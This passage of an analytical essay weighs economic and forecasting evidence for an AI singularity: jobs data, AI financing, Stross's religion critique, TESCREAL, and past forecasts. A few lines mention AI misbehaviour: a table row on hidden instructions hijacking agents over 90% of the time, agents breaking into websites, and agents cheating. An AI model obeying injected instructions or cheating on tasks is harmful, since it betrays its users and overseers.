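In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, the tasks that limit growth because AI can't yet do them. Optimists think AI will soon be able to do these too. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti's calculations do not rule this out, because they took their fastest rate from the history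 of computers, which has no precedent for AI that could do most research.

### Jobs to the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled and payrolls fell slightly, so the job market was weak but far from mass unemployment.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman sees AI reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though graphic designers who lose their jobs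 can't easily become electricians.

The count of layoffs could be too high or too low. Narayanan and his colleagues looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, and every company they examined was under financial pressure anyway. But the count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise because AI does the work.

Young people would notice those missing jobs first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) similarly reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably fallen.

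Hiring can fall for years while headcount stays steady. If a firm with 1,000 staff usually hires 50 young people a year, cutting that by a fifth means ten fewer hires, or 1% of its workforce. The firm looks almost unchanged, but one in five of the young people it would have hired has to look elsewhere.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. As Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the Canadian decline. It does not refute the American and French studies, which found a difference between exposed groups and others. But such a difference can have causes other than AI. For instance, technology firms that hired too many people during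 the pandemic would have cut back with or without AI.

Other studies find even smaller effects. O'Reilly cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. He also cites one by the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and wages grew faster in the 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest. Both studies predate the agents of late 2026. Most likely, AI has begun to make it harder for young people to start certain careers but has so far had little effect on the total number of jobs.

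Radiology shows why exposure to AI need not mean job losses. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so a tool that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay listed translators among the few workers with substantial job losses, but Narayanan said in 2026 that the number of translators had stayed more or less stable.

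### Use, productivity and revenue

AI adoption looks much higher when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The study estimated that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of work done with it about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise the economy's productivity by 10%. If AI doubled what people got done in an hour, they would need to use it for only 10% of their hours.

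Agents have since made AI much more useful, so the 2024 figures are probably too low for today. But the gain had not shown up clearly in national statistics by May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) described American GDP growth as average. On Jones and Tonetti's fastest path, growth is already 4.2% at the start of the simulation.

Revenue has grown much faster. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's output, but if it tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion, or about 2%, by July 2029.

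Revenue is better evidence than a survey of executives' hopes because it shows what customers are willing to pay, but it does not measure the value they receive. O'Reilly describes engineers at companies such as Meta who treat heavy use of AI as a sign of productivity, so some of the spending may be wasted. Some users also get far more from AI than they pay for it, and revenue does not capture that benefit.

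### O'Reilly and Loukides's signs

In December 2025 Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides listed signs that would point to an economic singularity, a bubble, or a normal technology, some of which concern money and chips. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. Demand from data centres has also made memory chips scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports an estimate that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity.

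| Sign | Seen by December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic singularity** | | |
| A jump in ability that surprises insiders, such as AI that understands physics and causes | Partly | AI solved famous mathematical problems but still misjudges simple pictures |
| Robots that can work in unfamiliar places | No | Nothing comparable to the progress in mathematics |
| Widespread job losses and a spike in bankruptcies | No | Unemployment is 4.0% |
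| New AI applications destroy famous companies | No | No clear case |
| Data centres stay busy for years | Too early | Many of them are new |
| Demand for AI matches or exceeds capacity | Probably | Revenue is soaring and memory chips are scarce |
| Energy prices keep spiking | Unclear | Fuel costs and ageing grids also affect prices |
| **Bubble** | | |
| AI companies keep financing each other | Yes | The Bank of England's warning |
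| Firms' AI projects stall at the trial stage | Mixed | Some firms have pulled back, but spending is rising fast |
| Investors demand profits that AI companies can't deliver | Not yet | Investors are still paying for expected profits |
| **Normal technology** | | |
| AI is useful but still needs human oversight | Yes | People steer or contribute to most of Google's code changes |
| Hidden instructions can still take over agents | Yes | Attacks work on some models over 90% of the time |
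| Success in coding does not carry over to other fields | Mostly no | AI has advanced in mathematics and on the Remote Labor Index |
| Regulation and liability slow adoption | Partly | They slow new medicines, but not doctors' use of chatbots |
| Professions keep AI out | Mostly no | Many lawyers and doctors use it themselves |
| Revenue grows strongly at companies that sell applications | Partly | OpenAI and Anthropic sell applications as well as access to models |
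| Firms report measurable returns | Partly | A fifth of companies get three quarters of the gains, according to the accountancy firm PwC |

Adding up the answers would be misleading because some signs fit more than one scenario. People would still supervise AI in the early years of a singularity, and companies could finance each other recklessly while building an excellent technology. The most informative signs are those that fit one scenario better than the others. Steady employment is evidence for the normal technology scenario, while AI's progress outside coding is evidence for an economic singularity.

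O'Reilly and Loukides also thought Anthropic was likely to go public before OpenAI. They took this as strong evidence that AI is a normal technology, because it meant Anthropic was building an ordinary business. Anthropic did file to go public in October 2026, but in its amended filing in November it also said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### Slow effects and late effects

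The calm job market is weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. The AI Futures Project expects one to begin inside AI companies, which employ very few people, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects either way. Neither group would be surprised by unemployment of 4.0% at this stage. The calm is stronger evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. If it lasts to the end of the decade, it will also be strong evidence against O'Reilly and Loukides's economic singularity, which is supposed to transform the economy by then.

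The gains from AI can also show up late in productivity statistics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. When a firm adopts a major technology, it must first spend money on new procedures and skills. Statisticians record the cost of these but not their value, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. A law firm that spent 2026 retraining its staff might look less productive that year and much more productive in 2028.

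People can use this explanation to excuse any disappointing figure. If the effects are only delayed, people should use AI for a growing share of their work, and the firms that reorganised first should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. PwC's finding that a fifth of companies get most of the gains fits this, but well-run companies tend to do better at everything. If hours of use levelled off while the models kept improving, that would point to a lasting limit.

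The two groups differ most clearly on what happens after a company builds AI that outperforms its best researchers. The AI Futures Project expects such AI to remove most of the remaining obstacles within years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of them to stay. If, a decade later, new medicines still took ten years to approve and offices still worked much as before, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the economy even though an intelligence explosion had taken place.

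## What belief in a singularity does if none comes

People who expect a singularity borrow money, lobby governments and choose careers because of it, long before anyone can tell whether they are right. They will have done these things even if no singularity comes. Stross thinks they have rebuilt Christianity out of technology without noticing.

### From Fyodorov to the Torment Nexus

Stross made the comparison in 2011, the week after his three arguments against the singularity, in a blog post about Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In a passage that Boing Boing (2011) quotes, Stross explains that Fyodorov thought humanity was on the way to perfection and saw death as the biggest sign that it was not there yet. He wanted people to unite against death, make everyone immortal, and bring back the dead to live forever too. Since this would soon overcrowd the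 world, he also wanted them to settle the oceans and space.

The Extropians discussed similar ideas, without the theology, on their mailing list a century later. Stross ended by asking, without answering, whether this ancestry should affect how we judge transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow their human limits.

He was blunter in December 2017, speaking to the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. In the published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), he calls transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". "Heresy" is a fair word for Fyodorov's scheme, at least. According to Dumsday's *Sergius Bulgakov’s Critique of N. F. Fedorov’s Technologized Resurrection*, Bulgakov, an Orthodox theologian, was already criticising the scheme in 1917.

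As his main evidence, Stross said that anyone who lays out the AI singularity as a narrative will find many places where it amounts to "and then a miracle happens". He also mentioned Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. On stage, he added that its inventors had in effect come up with original sin, and with Satan in the form of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

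Fyodorov has a place in the history of spaceflight because his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation. But Stross offers no evidence that the Californians of the 1990s got their ideas from Fyodorov. People who fear death and like machines could have arrived at the same hopes on their own.

In November 2023 Stross apologised for his part in "the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power", as quoted in Werdmuller (2023), *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*. The title comes from a joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which a writer invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Stross's article version, Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...*, cites Mark Zuckerberg, who spent $10 billion trying to build the Metaverse from Neal Stephenson's novel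 *Snow Crash*. Stross complains that billionaires like him mistake entertainment for a plan. He says science fiction writers recycle older stories to please an audience and foresee anything only by accident.

Readers can take a warning as an invitation. Noah Smith's reply to the article, *In defense of science fiction*, gives the example of Michael Lewis, who wrote *Liar's Poker* to warn people about the bond traders of the 1980s and then heard from crowds of fans asking how to become one. Stross's own novel *Accelerando* may have had the same effect. *There and Back Again*, a scholarly article on science fiction and transhumanism, cites it as an example of fiction that encourages belief in the singularity by making it seem normal.

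The 2023 complaint also undermines Stross's best-known argument from 2011, that nobody would want to build a human-like AI because nobody would buy one. As late as 2017 he said that only "some freaks in university cognitive science departments" wanted it. If billionaires are trying to build the machines in their favourite novels, believers can fund a human-like AI even if no customers want one.

### The TESCREAL bundle

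By 2023 Stross was using the label TESCREAL, which stands for seven overlapping beliefs and communities. The label comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped lead Google's work on ethical AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. The descriptions below follow Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the idea.

| Letter | Name | What its members believe or do |
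|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| E | Extropianism | We should settle space and become, or create, many new kinds of mind |
| S | Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| C | Cosmism | Almost the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | A community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better |
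| EA | Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence to do as much good as possible |
| L | Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously |

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL bundle drives the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to it. According to Jaiswal's summary of their evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read leading figures' writings, followed reports of who funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They found that eugenicists had developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, that many people belong to several of the groups, and that racist remarks and a fixation on IQ persist among them. They also found that current and former billionaires, including Elon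 Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, had put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Brennan thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is causing deaths. Yet both assume that AI is among the most important technologies, that the future will soon get very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread to other stars. An outsider who doesn't know they share these assumptions will find their quarrel baffling.

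But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in living forever. *Against TESCREALISM* adds that you can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things. This is a good reply to the charge that the beliefs are tainted by their origins. It is a weaker reply to the funding and overlapping membership that Gebru and Torres documented, which don't depend on how the beliefs are grouped.

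It is harder to establish whether the bundle *drives* the race, because the evidence shows what founders and funders believed but not what they would have done without those beliefs. Belief explains well why people founded OpenAI in 2015, when AGI had no customers, but it explains less in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of more than $100 billion a year. Stross offered a rival explanation in his 2017 talk, describing corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" that have to make money to survive, whatever else they are for. On that account, a company would keep building more general AI for as long as it sold, even if all the transhumanists on its staff left.

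Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the intellectual ancestry of the people building AI. Engineers test a product against its purpose, and a system meant to do everything has no definite purpose. They conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe. That goes too far, since a hospital can test a general model on the one job it needs done. But the developer can't test every use in advance, so people who skip their own tests will end up with half-baked AI.

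### What a likeness to religion can show

Readers answered Stross's question about ancestry within days, in a LessWrong discussion called *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. One pointed out that Pythagoras being a vegetarian does not mean all geometers must be. Another argued that by Stross's method, anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is an antisemite, because the Enlightenment owed a good deal to the Reformation, and Martin Luther, who started the Reformation, hated Jews. A third, who had little sympathy for transhumanism, liked the history but still thought the argument was guilt by association.

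They were right. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and neither does its resemblance to religion. Gebru and Torres count both hopes of paradise and fears of apocalypse as signs of religion, but any forecast of enormous change will contain one or the other. Warnings about nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation, even though they concern weapons that exist.

The remark about miracles is a better argument, because it is an objection to missing steps. It was a fair criticism of many popular accounts, and it may still be a fair criticism of uploading, since nobody knows how to copy a mind. For self-improving AI, though, Chalmers and the economists have replaced the miracle with a measurable quantity, the returns to research, which may turn out to be too low for a singularity.

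The likeness to religion can still help explain why people believe in a singularity. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a writer recalls carrying a book about transhumanism everywhere and hiding it in public, as if it were "a secret gospel". The writer had grown up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, and later wondered why they hadn't been more sceptical. Stross told AFP that this whole set of beliefs is the work of bright former Christians who have reinvented religion. One memoir can't support a claim that broad, but it describes how somebody could come to believe in a singularity without much evidence.

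If many people hold a belief for comfort, their confidence is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a singularity this century, and you ask an enthusiast. If the enthusiast would predict one in 90% of the cases where it is coming and in 85% of the cases where it isn't, a "yes" should raise your estimate only to 21%. If the second figure were 20%, a "yes" should raise it to 53%. The part of Stross's claim that holds up is that the enthusiasm of people who long for a singularity is poor evidence that one is coming, especially when the date they give falls within their own lifetimes. This doesn't weaken the evidence from METR's measurements or the proofs of 2026, and it applies equally to critics who would have called AI a fraud whatever it did.

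The philosophers Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord argued that believers are fideists, people who think faith needs no support from reason. A LessWrong reader replied that most believers think they need evidence and have it. They could be wrong about the evidence, but that is an ordinary mistake that better evidence can correct.

### Three hundred billion dollars of bonds

The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that companies are financing AI in ways that tie the world's financial system more closely together, so trouble in one part is more likely to spread. The main borrowers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The Bank expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's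 *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This is much larger than their debt because it covers leases, guarantees, backup facilities and commitments to future purchases as well as bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

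A Greek report on the warning, newmoney's *AI*, describes deals in which a technology giant invests in an AI developer and the developer uses the money to buy computing power from the same giant. If the investment is $10 billion, the giant then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. The deal amounts to ordinary supplier credit if the developer later earns $15 billion from the public, but if it earns only $2 billion, the giant loses both its investment and its best customer. Until the developer's earnings are known, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

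The Bank thinks these arrangements could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Worries about AI companies had already helped push the main share indices down by 4% to 6% in three months, though little of the trouble spread to other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

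Not all of this borrowing reflects belief in a singularity. A bond pays fixed interest however much AI earns, so a lender needs to believe only that AI will earn enough to pay that interest. A follower of Narayanan and Kapoor could lend on those terms. Borrowing is more closely tied to belief in a singularity when the borrower holds that belief. Elon Musk says we are already in the singularity, and in November his company SpaceX arranged a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips.

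People who have never heard of a singularity may be paying as well. The Bank says so much demand for capital could be raising interest rates around the world. If that added a tenth of a percentage point to mortgage rates, a household with a £200,000 mortgage would pay about £200 more a year.

### A summit and a career guide

The best-known case in policy is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, attended, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, interviewed Musk on stage. The governments issued a declaration calling for international cooperation on the risks of AI. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) quotes Stross as saying that the "whole panicky agenda" came out of stories by popular entertainers like himself.

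He was probably right that the stories had prepared people for the idea. But many AI experts had technical reasons to worry, and later events have supported them. In 2026 the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents. Governments that began to cooperate in 2023 because they feared superintelligence were somewhat better prepared for agents that break into websites.

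A more lasting objection is that attention is limited. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the present harms of AI, accepts that long-term risks are serious but complains that the movements most concerned with them receive "outsized resources". Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, a review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, reports his similar complaint that visions of the far future distract people from global warming, inequality and nuclear war.

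Belief also affects what people do for a living. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good. It calls nuclear security one of the best ways to improve the long-term future but, as Brennan notes, ranks it below its highest priorities. The risks of advanced AI have long been at the top of its list, so someone who follows the advice might study AI instead of arms control. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism*, thinks the AGI vision has captured a great deal of money and energy from talented people and may well be a dead end.

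If no singularity comes, how much people lose by having built their careers around one depends on the work they chose. A researcher who spent ten years on ways to stop AI agents from cheating will have done something useful either way, but one who spent ten years on the rights of uploaded minds may not have. Brennan argues that the disagreement behind these choices is more about facts than values. People who think AI could cause human extinction within thirty years work on AI, while others worry more about the climate.

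### Beliefs that come true because people hold them

People who believe in a singularity can make one more likely by paying for chips and researchers, but they can't change how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Their belief has less effect than that of bank depositors, who can make a bank fail by expecting it to and withdrawing their money. It has more effect than belief in a perpetual-motion machine, which won't work however many people invest.

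The returns to research, r, determine how much belief is needed. If investors want software efficiency to double every year in the simple model where AI does all the research, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) a year. Better software doubles the effort each year, and investors have to supply the rest of the growth by buying more chips.

| r | Growth in research effort needed each year | Growth in chips needed each year | Chips after ten years |
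|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | about 1,000 times as many |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | about 20 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | none | the same number |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | none | the same number |

When r is 1 or more, believers only have to fund the research until AI can do it. After that, progress keeps up its pace or accelerates whether or not anyone still believes in a singularity, and the belief will have helped to bring one about. When r is below 1, investors have to spend more every year just to keep up the pace, and progress slows once they lose confidence. They will have paid for much better software without getting a singularity, and they will still owe the money they borrowed.

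For years, an AI boom looks the same from the inside whether or not it leads to a singularity, because spending rises and the models improve either way. Rapid improvement doesn't prove that believers in a singularity are right, since they are paying for some of it.

Belief can also produce half-baked AI directly. A company that could spend $5 million fixing a fault in its product will sensibly wait if it expects next year's model not to have the fault. If each new model still has the fault, and the company stays just as confident about the next one, customers could live with it for a decade. A company that expected slow progress would have paid for the repair in the first year.

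### After a boom, and after a mistake

Investors who are wrong about their profits can still leave something useful behind. Britain kept its railways after the mania of the 1840s, and the internet boom of the 1990s left cables and companies that people still use. An AI bust would leave power lines, buildings, trained models and many proved theorems.

A collapse in AI investment would leave less usable equipment than the collapse in railway investment did, because chips go out of date quickly. Suppose a $100 billion data centre consists of $60 billion of chips that last five years and $40 billion of buildings and power supplies that last thirty. If the owner goes bankrupt after five years, the buyer gets about $33 billion worth of useful assets. Nearly all of the track, bridges and tunnels of a railway that age would still have been usable.

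A boom can also leave harmful business practices behind. Stross said in his 2017 talk that paying for the public web with advertising was the terrible mistake of 1995. Companies went on making money by competing for people's attention after the internet bubble burst, and Stross blames this for much of the political anger since. If pressure from lenders leads AI companies to turn to advertising, or to products that people find hard to stop using, their customers could still be living with the results long after the bonds have been repaid.

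Disbelief in a singularity can also do harm if one does come. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if an intelligence explosion happened, but would otherwise be useless. The programme is worth funding if the chance of an explosion is above 10%. A government that is sure there will be no explosion won't fund it, and will learn of its mistake too late to start.

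Reasoning from tiny chances of disaster can justify almost anything if the imagined damage is large enough, and philosophers treat that as a problem to solve. But Brennan points out that most people who worry about AI think disaster is likely and will come soon, and hardly any of them are relying on a one-in-a-billion chance.

Stross gives the European Union's cookie rule as an example of what happens when governments wait. The rule, which requires websites to warn visitors about the small files that track them, would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, he said. It arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people online.

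## Forecasts of a singularity and how earlier ones fared

A government deciding whether to pay for protection against an intelligence explosion needs to know roughly how likely one is. There has never been one, so its likelihood can't be estimated from past frequency. Forecasters have instead split the question into easier ones or extrapolated trends, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

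### Multiplying the steps

In 2011, Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split Vinge's forecast into three steps. In step A, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans within a hundred years. In step B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. In step C, this changes the world beyond recognition. Each step needs the one before it, so the probability of a singularity is

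p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen, a physicist, asked which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than arguing for particular ones. He ruled out anything close to 0 or 1 because nobody understood brains or AI well enough to be so sure. People also tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. The table shows the ends of the range he considered moderate.

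| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level AI within a century | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B: rapid self-improvement, given A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: a transformed world, given B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Singularity | 1.2% | 51% |

The range widens to 0.2% to 73% with the most extreme values he thought anyone could defend. This is too wide to settle whether a safety programme is worth its cost, but the method shows where people disagree. By 2026, few informed people would still give step A a probability as low as 0.2. If both forecasters raise it to 0.95 and change nothing else, the cautious one gets 6% and the generous one 61%. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about self-improvement and its effects.

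The answer also depends on how many steps the forecaster lists, and a sceptic can make almost any future look unlikely by listing enough of them. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that almost any step can be split into smaller ones. If the generous forecaster splits each step in two and gives every half a probability of 0.8, the product falls from 51% to 26%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied, correctly, that the equation stays true however many steps there are. But to keep the total the same, the forecaster has to raise the probability of each half to about 0.89, and people who think 0.8 sounds generous may not do so.

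Forecasters who estimate each step separately and then multiply can instead get too low a probability, because they miss dependence between the steps. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to engineer. If it is easy, steps A and B each have a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the true chance that both happen is half of 81% plus half of 1%, or 41%. Building human-level AI would be evidence that intelligence is easy to engineer, which would make step B much more likely too.

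The product also omits other routes to the same outcome. Another reader noted that human-level software could transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because companies could copy it cheaply and run it fast. Step C would then not depend on step B, and the true probability would be higher than the product.

### Forecasts from 1993 to 2014

In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but 2030 has not yet passed. If AI surpasses people in general by then, his will be an unusually accurate long-range forecast about technology.

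Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are still in the future, but some of his intermediate forecasts can already be checked. According to Fourmilab's review of *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has by about 2020. His lower estimate for the brain was 10^16 calculations per second, and a $700 graphics card of 2020 could do about 3 × 10^13. The card therefore provided less than 1/200 of the computing power per dollar that he forecast. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, his forecast was about 16 years too early.

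This mistake affected his forecast for 2029 less than one might expect, because AI companies bought enormous numbers of expensive chips instead of waiting for cheap hardware. Kurzweil also thought engineers would get to human-level AI by working out how the brain does it, but nobody built today's models that way. He could therefore turn out to be right about the date even if much of his reasoning was wrong.

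The sceptics of that period have done worse. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson wrote that if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He said that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. This was a good reply, but it applies to optimists too, since someone who doesn't know how to build AI can't know that it is close.

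William Hertling, another novelist, replied to Naam's 2014 essay on why the singularity was further off than it appeared. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying uncertain factors. Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one after another. At 12 hours of training and testing per idea, a single round would take 1.4 years. But he expected a slow takeoff in twenty or thirty years, because falling prices would let the same AI run on 100 computers a decade later and on one computer a decade after that.

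It is too early to tell whether either forecast is right. Hertling correctly predicted that companies would invest heavily in general AI, which Naam had doubted. Hertling ruled out a hard takeoff because he thought an AI that large could not run many tests at once, but that reason has weakened now that AI companies run experiments in parallel. Naam gave no date beyond "quite a long time", so his forecast is hard to judge. He correctly expected better software that understands what people want.

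### Stross's bubble

On LessWrong, Stross made a forecast with a much shorter deadline, that the AI bubble would burst "in the next few months". He wrote this no later than 23 February 2026, the date of an archived copy of the discussion. Even if "a few months" means six, the deadline had passed by late August.

The bubble did not burst in those months. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning more than ever. Anthropic went public in November, as Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*, and investors were still willing to buy its shares. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that share prices then fell sharply enough for President Trump to intervene to have Jensen Huang reinstated as head of Nvidia. The fall came too late for Stross's forecast, and a drop of a few percent in the main indices is hardly a burst bubble. If AI shares crash in 2027, he will have been right that there was a bubble but wrong about when it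 would burst.

A LessWrong reader had asked Stross to make his forecast testable, for example by saying he was 80% sure that Nvidia's share price would be a fifth lower in six months. That would have been worth doing, because people could argue for years about what counts as "burst".

### Todd's scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

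| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
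| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The forecasts about mathematics were the most embarrassing miss. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 was 2054, and Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

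Forecasters' underestimates of progress on the tests don't necessarily mean that people also underestimate the chance of a singularity. If progress has run 1.5 times as fast as forecasters expected, then a milestone they put 20 years away should be only about 13 years away, but this correction works only if the milestone lies on the same trend as the tests. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too slow was that he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. One wrong guess about that trend could produce all six misses in the table, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence of bias.

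Forecasts about messier work have instead overestimated AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and impossible requests. Extrapolations from test scores predicted task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

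Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR rates its test tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. A hundredfold gap is also less than seven doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, AI would close it in a little over two years. But Naam found that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

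Forecasters have therefore underestimated progress on tests, overestimated it on messy tasks, and been roughly right about the economy. AI research includes work that is much like a test, such as writing a faster program for a chip, and messier work, such as deciding which research direction to abandon. Todd's scores are a good reason to doubt claims that AI will soon stop improving at checkable work, but they are weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion is close.

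### A forecast that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project publishes its changes of mind, so outsiders can follow them.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* describes superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | A new model gives 2031 for AI that can do nearly all coding, and 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moves his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
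| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

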